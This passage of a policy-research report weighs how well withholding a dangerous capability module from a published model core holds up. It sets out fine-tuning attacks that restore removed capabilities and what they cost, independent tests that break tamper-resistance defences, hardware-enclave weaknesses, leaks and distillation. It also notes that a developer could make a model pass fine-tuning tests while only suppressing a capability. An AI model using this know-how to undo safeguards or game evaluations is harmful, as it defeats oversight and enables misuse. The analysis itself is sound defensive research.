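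Wei and colleagues also tested how much of the missing data a person would need. They left one virus species out of the fine-tuning data and trained on its close relatives. After less than one hour of computing, the model predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. Prediction was much harder to restore when they left out a whole genus, a broader group. In one case, 1,000 fine-tuning steps improved the prediction measure by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement. Restricting the data on a single species would achieve little if data on its relatives stayed public.

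They add that their findings don't show a real-world threat, because the model's predictions remain modest even after fine-tuning.

### Full recovery in a protein model

Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, supplied the missing comparison by training both versions themselves. They used the design of ESM-2. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 learns by predicting amino acids hidden from it during training.

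The team trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. At every size, it trained one model on all the data and others on data with viral proteins filtered out. The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the sequences, and the widest removed 4.8%, including proteins from other organisms that resemble viral ones.

At three billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered ones improved on viral proteins only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones did.

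Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then reversed the loss. The team counted a capability as recovered once the filtered model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive case was predicting hidden amino acids at three billion parameters, which took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 ($47 to $79). Recovering the average score on mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or roughly $16 to $23 on the same assumptions.

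Compared with the original training, this is very little:

Pretraining: 6 × 3 billion × 315 billion = 5,670 exaFLOPs

Lower bound: 14 / 5,670 ≈ 0.25%

Upper bound: 24 / 5,670 ≈ 0.42%

At the same price per hour, pretraining the model would have cost about $19,000.

The restored models had few defects. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning made predictions for non-viral proteins slightly worse, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap it had closed for viral proteins. The largest restored model was also a good starting point for further training. After extra training on laboratory measurements, it came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on viral proteins, while an unrestored filtered model stayed 0.063 behind.

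Part of the capability returned even without viral data. When the team fine-tuned the filtered three-billion-parameter model on measurements from non-viral proteins only, its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. Related data can therefore replace some of what a developer withholds, though in this case far from all of it.

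"Full recovery" here refers to average scores. On individual tests, restored models scored as much as 0.136 below their unfiltered counterparts. The team trained each model only once and stopped pretraining well before the original ESM-2 developers did. Longer pretraining would probably have widened the gap that fine-tuning had to close. But the team tried only one form of fine-tuning and thinks there may be attacks that need fewer resources.

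### Whether larger models are harder to restore

All of these models are much smaller than Kimi K3, so it matters whether recovery becomes harder as models grow. The absolute cost of recovery rises with model size. In the table, the recovery figures for predicting hidden amino acids come from Maiwald and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from the arithmetic above.

| Parameters | Pretraining (exaFLOPs) | Recovery (exaFLOPs) | Share of pretraining |
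|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 284 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 1,229 | 4.1–4.6 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 5,670 | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% |

Restoring a capability takes more compute in a larger model, partly because every training step does. Expressing that compute as a share of pretraining compute corrects for this, but the evidence conflicts on whether the share grows with model size. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it does. They note that this contradicts a finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which studied GPT-2-type language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

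The protein results are weaker evidence that the share grows than that the cost grows. The share clearly rises between 150 million and 650 million parameters. But the range for three billion includes the whole range for 650 million, so the share could have risen, stayed level or fallen from 650 million to three billion.

A larger model learns more from each step of fine-tuning, but it also has more to regain, because the unfiltered model it must match has learned more about the subject. Maiwald and colleagues agree with Rathi and Radford that filtering opens a wider gap in larger models. In the protein models, the wider gap outweighed the faster learning, but the balance could easily differ for written text. The protein models were also all pretrained on the same amount of data, whereas developers normally give larger models more.

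GRAM's larger models regained less after fine-tuning, but they also faced a much weaker attack relative to their training data. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens at every size, while the training data grew with the model. This sample was equivalent to about 22% of the data on each removed subject for the 50-million-parameter model, but only about 0.2% for the five-billion-parameter model. The trend therefore can't show how a larger model would hold up against someone who also collected more text.

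The uncertainty matters a great deal for the largest models. If a developer spent $100 million on computing to train one, recovery would cost $400,000 at 0.4% of that amount, or $50,000 at 0.05%. The higher cost would exclude nearly all hobbyists but not a large company or a state. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, and both would drop if computing prices fell.

### Missing information and slow recovery

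Rosati and colleagues proved that a model containing no information about a subject is not necessarily slow to learn it. The speed of recovery depends on how the model's outputs change when somebody adjusts its weights, and a measure of what the model contains at release doesn't describe that.

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the difference. It multiplies its input x by both:

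output = a × b × x

Suppose a model outputs a × b × x, where a and b are its weights and the input x is always 1 or −1, and the missing capability is to repeat the input. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0 and contains no information about x. A single training step can still change a to 1, which makes the model perfect. If both weights are 0, the output is equally uninformative, but a small change to either weight alone has no effect on it. Ordinary training therefore has no direction in which to adjust the weights, and the model never recovers.

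The general argument runs as follows. Let I be the amount of information left in a model, and let B(I) be a guaranteed minimum number of steps to recovery that depends only on I. The guarantee has to hold for every model with that amount of information, including the one that recovers fastest. Since a model with no information can recover in one step,

B(0) ≤ 1

and a guarantee of one step is worthless. In the example, the useful weight b = 1 plays the role of the general knowledge in a core. It says nothing about the missing subject but makes it very quick to learn.

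Rosati and colleagues also tested the idea on the Deep Ignorance models. They rescaled some of the weights so that the changes cancelled out and the model's outputs stayed the same. This needs no data or training, but it changes how the model responds to fine-tuning. They then gave each model the same short course of training on biology questions, 293 steps, and repeated it three times:

| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on new questions |
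|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the questions it had trained on. On new questions, shown in the last column, it closed roughly 60% of the gap and left the filtered model six points behind. The paper calls the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had measured an artefact of how the weights were arranged, which is too strong a claim given this result. With only three runs, even the remaining gap is uncertain. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000-step one and trained the models on question answering instead of scientific text.

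Rosati and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which may matter more in practice. They rescaled the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one, although it had lost none of its knowledge. After the same 293 steps, it scored only 42.7% on new questions. A developer could therefore, by accident or on purpose, publish a model that passes a simple fine-tuning test but only suppresses virology. The scrubbed model from their small experiment was an example, needing 280 fine-tuning steps before rescaling and 25 afterwards.

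Outsiders who want to check that a module is absent should therefore try several kinds of attack, including some that rearrange the weights first. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering or unlearning can slow an attacker down, but they argue that a developer can't promise slow recovery merely because the information is gone. Research on training meant to resist fine-tuning could examine whether some other property of a model would support such a promise.

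### Data, skill and proof

All the prices above assume that the person already has the right data. This is a fair assumption for proteins, because most viral sequences are public. Written knowledge about a dangerous subject is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of about 24,000 documents in their attack, and producing it together with related collections and tests had cost its makers more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues guess that good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant help from experts.

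That guess may be too high, because the $200,000 also paid for writing and checking test questions, which an attacker could skip. It may also be too low, because the collection was a fairly harmless substitute made for research, and truly dangerous knowledge may be scarcer and harder to recognise. Nobody has measured how much worse a restored model becomes if its training texts are cheap and badly chosen. If the difference is small, the need for good training data will be a weak barrier.

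Some capabilities would be easier to restore than others because more of the relevant training data is public. A great deal of instructional material and program code on hacking is public, for instance. A capability that depends on unpublished laboratory experience would be much harder to rebuild, no matter how cheap the computing.

Fine-tuning also takes some skill, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might want to restore a model can't yet do it. This is probably the least durable barrier, because skilled people can share the models they restore and AI agents can do much of the engineering.

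Finally, a higher test score is weak evidence that a dangerous ability has returned. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology texts to make them false, hoping that training on them would further reduce their filtered models' knowledge. Fine-tuning on these texts often raised the models' scores instead. The false texts can't have taught the models correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became more familiar with biological language and got better at guessing. Some of the recovery in other experiments with multiple-choice questions could have the same cause.

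The protein tests avoid this problem because they compare predictions with real sequences and laboratory measurements. But Maiwald and colleagues caution that these tests are also only proxies, and that nobody has established how a given correlation translates into the ability to cause harm.

This problem is worse for an outsider trying to restore the capability. Researchers can tell that a capability is back by comparing the restored model with an unrestricted one. An outsider doesn't have the developer's full model, so they can't tell whether 50 more hours of training would help, or whether the model has only learned to sound like a virologist.

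## Encrypting the module or hardening the weights

Anyone with suitable data can cheaply restore much of a missing capability by fine-tuning. A developer may therefore want to change the core's weights before publication so that fine-tuning works badly on them.

A vaccine maker that the developer has vetted may refuse to send confidential research to another company's servers, and the developer may not want to hand over an unencrypted copy of its virology module. The developer could instead supply an encrypted copy that runs only inside protected hardware.

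### Running an encrypted module

Ordinary encryption stops protecting a file once the processor decrypts it, as with a film on a DVD. Confidential computing also protects data while the processor is using it. As Anthropic explains in a paper on AI inference, it relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system and administrator can't read its memory.

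Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes how a developer can deliver a whole model this way. The developer sends the customer encrypted weights and the software that runs them. When the customer's machine loads the software into a TEE, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The graphics processor (GPU) also produces a signed report. This process is called attestation.

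A key-release service compares these reports with the developer's list of approved hardware and software. If they match, the service sends the decryption key into the TEE, where the software decrypts the weights and runs the model. Data passing between the main processor and the GPU stays encrypted too. Unlike a DVD player, which came with its key inside, the machine receives the key only after passing the check. The developer could stop sending keys to a customer it no longer trusted, which would lock the module the next time the machine restarted.

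The core would have to run inside the TEE as well, even though it is public. A GRAM module exchanges numbers with the core at every layer, so if the core ran outside, the customer could record what entered and left the module and train a copy on those records. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model split between two machines. They add that it is not well understood how the difficulty changes with the size of the model or of the hidden portion.

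Casper and colleagues also consider homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. It would remove the need for special hardware, but current versions are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

### Demands on the customer

The customer needs data-centre equipment. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs support this protection. *C8s* (2026) adds that the main processor must support it too, and its system requires server chips with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Nvidia says a protected system runs at up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected one, so the main drawbacks are the need for these machines and the loss of freedom to change the software. A laboratory that wanted to fine-tune the model with the virology module attached would need the developer to approve the fine-tuning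 program.

In Nvidia's design, the developer also can't see what the customer asks or what the model answers. That privacy is the attraction for a vaccine maker, but it means the developer wouldn't notice if one of the company's employees started asking how to make a virus more dangerous. The developer could require the approved software to include a monitoring program, though some customers would then see little advantage over hosted access.

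Companies have begun to distribute proprietary models in this form. In May 2026, Nvidia announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers kept on customers' premises, and that SpaceXAI's models would follow. Deepgram uses the same technology for its voice models. A company called OPAQUE has also proposed an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

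All of these schemes protect a company's whole model against copying. No developer appears to have published a core openly and supplied a dangerous module in encrypted form.

### Hands on the machine

A TEE protects against the customer's software much better than against physical tampering. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, explains that the design assumes whoever physically hosts the machine will not attack the chips. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise excludes physical attacks from its scheme's coverage. A cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers and would risk its reputation by doing so. But a customer who runs the module on their own premises has physical access to the machine and may want the weights.

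Until recently, such attacks seemed too expensive for most people because earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. The team extracted the secret attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false reports about what a machine was running. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, a few weeks after two related ones.

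Someone who could forge these reports might get a key-release service to send the key for a virology module to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will prevent physical attacks. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

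Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

A developer can reduce the physical risk by sending keys only to machines in guarded data centres, where *TEE Anchor* (2026) expects much better resistance to these attacks. But an ordinary attestation report does not show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signed report that ties the machine to a known cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues say several projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved individual processors.

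With such a check, the vaccine maker could rent a protected machine from a cloud company and keep its research hidden from both that company and the developer. But it could no longer run the module in its own building unless the developer trusted the building's security.

A single failure would also have severe consequences, because anyone who extracted the decrypted module could publish it, and it would work with every copy of the core. It would be the developer's original, so nobody would have to collect virology texts or wonder whether a rebuilt version was any good. For a capability that depends on scarce data, attacking one customer's server could well be cheaper than fine-tuning. Encrypting the module is safer than giving vetted customers an unencrypted copy, but less safe than keeping it on the developer's own servers.

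### Simulating the attacker during training

Encrypting the module doesn't stop people from fine-tuning the public core, so researchers have tried to make weights that are hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024.

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model until it refuses harmful requests. TAR adjusts it so that it would still refuse after an attack. The training program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would. It then measures how harmful the copy has become and changes the original weights in the direction that would have made the attack less successful. The program repeats this many times with different simulated attacks. In simplified form, it minimises

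total loss = G(θ) + λH(θ′)

where θ is the model's weights and θ′ is what they become after the simulated attack. G measures how badly the model performs on ordinary text, H measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and λ sets the balance between them.

The simulation takes a lot of compute because every adjustment requires running a small attack, so in practice the attacks have to be short. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own TAR models for *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, and each simulated attack lasted 4 to 16 steps, while a real attacker can run thousands.

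### Making fine-tuning slow or destructive

Other methods are meant to slow fine-tuning. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is how quickly the error falls as the weights change. Suppose a weight has to move by 1 before a harmful skill returns. With a slope of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.1 per step, so the skill returns after 10 steps. If the developer can reduce the slope to 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps. But the slope may be small only near the published weights, in which case training speeds up once the model has moved some distance from them.

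A hardening method called Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalises the model according to how much that step helped the attacker. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiment showed that a developer can make a model learn slowly without removing any of its knowledge.

Some defences let the attack proceed but try to make it ruin the model. One of them, SEAM, arranges the weights so that any step towards harmful answers is a step away from competence. Let g be the slope of the loss on harmful answers and b the slope of the loss on ordinary text, each written as a list with one number per weight. If η is the learning rate, a training step on harmful answers changes the two losses by approximately

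change in harmful loss = −η(g · g)

change in ordinary loss = −η(g · b)

Take a model with two weights, where g = (2, 1), b = (−1, 0) and η = 0.01, so g · g = 5 and g · b = −2. The harmful loss falls by 0.05, as the attacker wants, but the ordinary loss rises by 0.02. If this continued for long enough, the model would comply with harmful requests but no longer be capable enough to help with them.

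Any of these methods could make a core less useful to legitimate users, who also rely on fine-tuning. For example, a core hardened against virology might be slow to learn from a hospital's notes on infectious diseases.

### Independent tests

Designers usually test a defence against attacks they choose themselves, and often report that it withstands thousands of steps or examples. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

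*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, against nine kinds of attack. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model could be pushed above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

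TAR did slightly better than most, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of this drop came from failing to give answers in the required format. Few developers would publish a core that had lost so much general ability.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After careful tuning, Booster reduced the harmfulness of one attacked model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of another only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence might stop a company from accidentally removing safeguards when it fine-tunes a model on its own data.

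*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the defences fail against stronger attacks. It argues that each of the 15 defences it examines protects against only a limited form of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. The attacker decides how long to train after the developer has settled on a defence and published the model.

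They tested six of the defences on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

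One defence, VAA, came close to working. It kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable than undefended Zephyr from the start (0.425 against 0.664). In some other runs the model became more harmful but lost general ability, so the harmfulness score overstates the attacker's gain. Each run was done only once, and all used the same set of harmful examples, so the exact figures could change, but the overall direction is hard to dispute.

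Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and SEAM both leave harmful knowledge in the weights, where people can reach it without fine-tuning.

All of these tests measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests, a capability that is mostly suppressed rather than absent. They don't show how well the same defences would work on a core that had never learned virology. Such a core would at least contain less for an attacker to uncover. Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistant training might work better if developers ran it for longer or during pretraining, and that models that truly lack knowledge of a subject could help researchers design better methods.

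Another reason to combine the two approaches is that, according to Casper and colleagues, one unlearning method stopped O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models from using dangerous information pasted into the prompt. They also report that fine-tuning could undo this.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

People who work on these defences can reply that nobody expects the defences to be unbreakable. Casper and colleagues say such techniques can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". On this view, a safeguard that makes an attack 100 times more expensive may be worth having even if a determined person can still beat it, because many people will give up.

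This is reasonable in principle, but its force depends on how much the attack costs without the defence. The 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models cost about $50, so 100 steps would cost about 50 cents. A defence that raised the requirement from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the cost by 100 but add less than $50. If the attack on a much larger model initially cost $1,000, the same increase would raise it to $100,000, which would rule out most individuals. Even then, one group that could afford the attack might publish the result for everyone else.

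Current defences may not greatly increase the training needed to make a model harmful. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, the defended model became more harmful over about the same amount of training as the undefended one.

To show that a defence works in this sense, researchers would have to attack the defended model and an otherwise identical undefended one, and record how harmful and how capable each becomes as the attacker spends more. Zloczower and colleagues call the results cost curves. The useful figure is the ratio

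M = C(defended) / C(undefended)

where C is the price of the cheapest attack that brings the model to a chosen level of harmfulness without ruining its general ability. It has to be the cheapest attack because the attacker can choose. Suppose one attack costs $5 on the undefended model and $500 on the defended one, while another costs $8 and $20. A researcher who tried only the first would report that the defence multiplies the cost by 100. The true figure is at most 20 / 5 = 4.

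Estimates of the effort an attack takes should also count failed attempts. An attacker who doesn't know which settings work may have to try dozens of them, as Hossain and colleagues did. A defence that forces this search has some value, but only until somebody publishes settings that work.

For a missing module, researchers should compare two cores that lack it, only one of which has been hardened. They would train both on increasing amounts of virology text and measure how much of the capability returned. The number of documents may matter more than the number of steps, because extra steps are easy to add while good texts may be hard to find. A core that needed ten times as many virology papers would be a much greater obstacle than one that needed ten times as many passes through the same papers. Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of training, not the number of different examples,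 so their results can't show whether any of these defences increases the number of documents needed.

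## Getting the capability from somewhere else

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers rebuilt missing capabilities from outside data. Someone who wants a missing capability could instead obtain a leaked copy of the module, train the core on answers from the developer's hosted model, give the core suitable documents to read, or download another company's model that already has the skill. Any of these four alternatives can work even if the developer removed the module perfectly.

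### Leaks

A withheld module still exists on the developer's computers, and perhaps on those of vetted users. Anyone who can copy it can publish it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

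In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of one of the customers Mistral had chosen for early access. The copy carried a watermark, which may help a company trace a leak but doesn't get the weights back.

Both of these leaks involved whole models, and a module is much easier to copy because it is smaller. At two bytes per parameter, one of the 49-million-parameter modules from the GRAM experiments takes up about 98 megabytes. A module of the same relative size for Kimi K3 would take up about 95 gigabytes, compared with 1.56 terabytes for the published model.

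File size is part of how companies protect their weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that stealing such a large file would take a long time. If a limit like this made copying the 800-million-parameter core take 30 days, copying a module a sixteenth of that size would take less than two.

Publishing the core also makes the module more worth stealing, because a thief needs only the module to have the complete model. If the model were fully closed, the thief would have to steal all of it.

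The developer's best protection is to keep the module on its own servers and let few employees handle the file. If it has to give out copies, it can mark each one differently, which may deter customers who expect a leak to be traced to them. After publishing the core, it could also train its hosted copy further together with the module, so that a stolen module works poorly with the public core. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a little fine-tuning might make the stolen module work well again.

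### Distillation from the hosted model

Keeping the module on a server protects the file, but vetted users still receive the module's answers and could train another model on them to acquire the module's skills. This is called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but outsiders can do it too. In March 2023, a group at Stanford collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them for less than $100. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions in much the same way as OpenAI's model.

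A dishonest vetted user could ask the hosted model thousands of virology questions and fine-tune the public core on the answers. The developer's own model would do the difficult work of selecting and explaining the material.

Laboratories disclosed large-scale distillation in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies bought access from resellers that mixed their requests with ordinary customers' traffic and replaced each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

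OpenAI made a similar accusation that February, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

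Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as important. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a Chinese industry researcher, Tian Feng, who calls distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. A US government advisory in September accused six Chinese companies, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

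The February campaigns mainly targeted programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. They don't show that anyone has distilled a dangerous capability, but they give an idea of how much text can be collected. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 150 million tokens. That is roughly as much distinct text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their 10,000-step attack, which went through its documents twice.

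A virology module would have far fewer users than Claude, so collecting answers on this scale would be harder to hide. A laboratory that normally asked 20 questions a day would need about 20 years to collect 150,000 answers, and it would be conspicuous if it tried to do so in a month. But it could collect 500 answers in 25 days without changing its habits, and those would equal the half-million-token sample that Roland and colleagues used to restore part of a capability.

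### What permitted answers give away

Distillation can transfer some dangerous capabilities to an open model even when the commercial model refuses dangerous questions from everyone its developer hasn't vetted. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked well-protected commercial models harmless questions about subjects close to dangerous chemistry, then fine-tuned open models on the answers. On hazardous chemistry tasks, this closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and an unrestricted commercial one. The gains were larger when the commercial model was more capable and when the open model was trained on more answers.

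This result may not carry over fully to a core that lacks a module, such as virology, because that core has less knowledge of the subject to start with. Nobody had removed chemistry from the open models in the experiment, so some of their improvement probably came from learning to use what they already knew.

Lee and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence when they trained new models on the outputs of models that had gone through unlearning. The new models learned the permitted skills, but the suppressed skills were much harder to restore in them than in the unlearned models. A skill that a model doesn't show is apparently difficult to pass on to a model trained from scratch on its outputs. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning to restore the suppressed skills.

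However, a published core shares nearly all of its weights with the hosted model, which may matter because of an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the same starting model, fine-tuned on those numbers, developed the same preference. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting models. In a small image-recognition experiment, a network recognised handwritten digits with more than 50% accuracy after being trained to match another network's outputs on random noise, again only when both had started from the same weights.

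These experiments are weak evidence that a model could learn virology from another model's answers about cooking. The language experiments transferred preferences and attitudes rather than bodies of knowledge, and the digit network copied raw numerical outputs that a hosted service doesn't have to reveal. Researchers could test this directly with GRAM by fine-tuning the core on harmless answers written with the virology module on, then checking whether the core gets better at virology.

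The simplest precaution is to switch the module off for everyone who has no reason to use it. Ordinary customers then receive answers from the core alone, so training the public core on those answers adds little new knowledge. By contrast, a conventional hosted model trained to refuse virology questions still uses its virology knowledge, where relevant, when answering questions it doesn't refuse.

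The developer can verify vetted users' identities, limit the number of questions they ask and look for patterns in those questions. Anthropic says distillation shows up as many similar prompts on a narrow subject, and that it has built classifiers to detect them and shares its findings with other companies. Detection would be less reliable for a virology module, because virologists also have legitimate reasons to ask many narrow questions. The developer can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model, although Moonshot reportedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

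### Documents placed in front of the model

A language model can use information in its prompt that it did not learn in training. Pasting a virology paper into the prompt, or connecting the core to a search engine, may therefore be enough to supply the withheld capability.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, other people would find hard, and anyone could answer after reading the abstract. The closed-book version of the test gave the model only the question. The open-book version added the abstract, and the filtered models did well on that version.

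Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but every defence failed against an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. Someone who has already paid for fine-tuning can add the documents at almost no extra cost.

A person has to find the right document first. The documents in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning collection averaged about 6,000 tokens, so a million-token prompt would hold only about 160 of the 24,000 documents. A search program can select a few for each question, but the user has to supply a good question, and a novice may not know what to ask.

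O'Brien and colleagues argue that this limits the danger, because a person who can search for a document could read it without a model. That is convincing for an expert, but a novice may be unable to follow a virology paper, and a core that is good at general biology could explain it, translate it or compare it with ten others. This help relies on skills the developer wanted to keep in the core.

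The open-book test shows that a model can get missing facts from documents, but each abstract contained the answer, so the model only had to read carefully. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real biological misuse may require more than factual knowledge, such as interpreting images and using tools. An experienced virologist whose cell culture has died can think of several likely causes and knows which to check first. Papers mostly describe procedures that worked, and much of what goes wrong is never written down.

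Hacking similarly requires both knowledge and skill. The core can learn from a manual in the prompt how a type of software flaw works. But breaking into a network may take dozens of steps, and the model has to notice when one fails, guess why and try another approach. Developers teach this partly by having models practice on tasks that a program can check, and a few documents can't replace that practice. However, training on ordinary programming also teaches a model to find and correct errors, so a core that is good at software may already have much of the skill.

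Once the developer has published the core, it can do little about the documents people give the model. Before publication, it can apply circuit breaking, which helps against people who don't fine-tune. It could also define the module more broadly so that the core understands less of what it reads, but this would make the core somewhat less useful to legitimate users. Withholding seems most worthwhile for skills that depend on practice or scarce texts, and least worthwhile for facts that a search engine can find.

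For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this weakness to control access. The developer could filter the model and give only trusted users a database of dual-use documents. This would avoid training a separate module, but a leaked database would work with any model.

### Rival models with the same skill

People who want a capability may not need this core. If another company publishes a comparable model that includes the capability, they can use that one, and the first developer's safeguard no longer protects anybody. How soon this happens depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

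The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to work requiring over ten years' experience, Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months before it.

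The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI has less confidence in the network results because they come from fewer tests, and because a model that stalls may be bad at long-term planning rather than at hacking. It also warned that the comparison didn't show how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability had jumped that April.

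AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

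The agencies also used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop attacks on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page programs. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

One success in ten is more useful than it sounds, because a person with the weights can run a model as often as they like. But a real network may be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a deliberate way in, and failed attempts on a real network might alert somebody.

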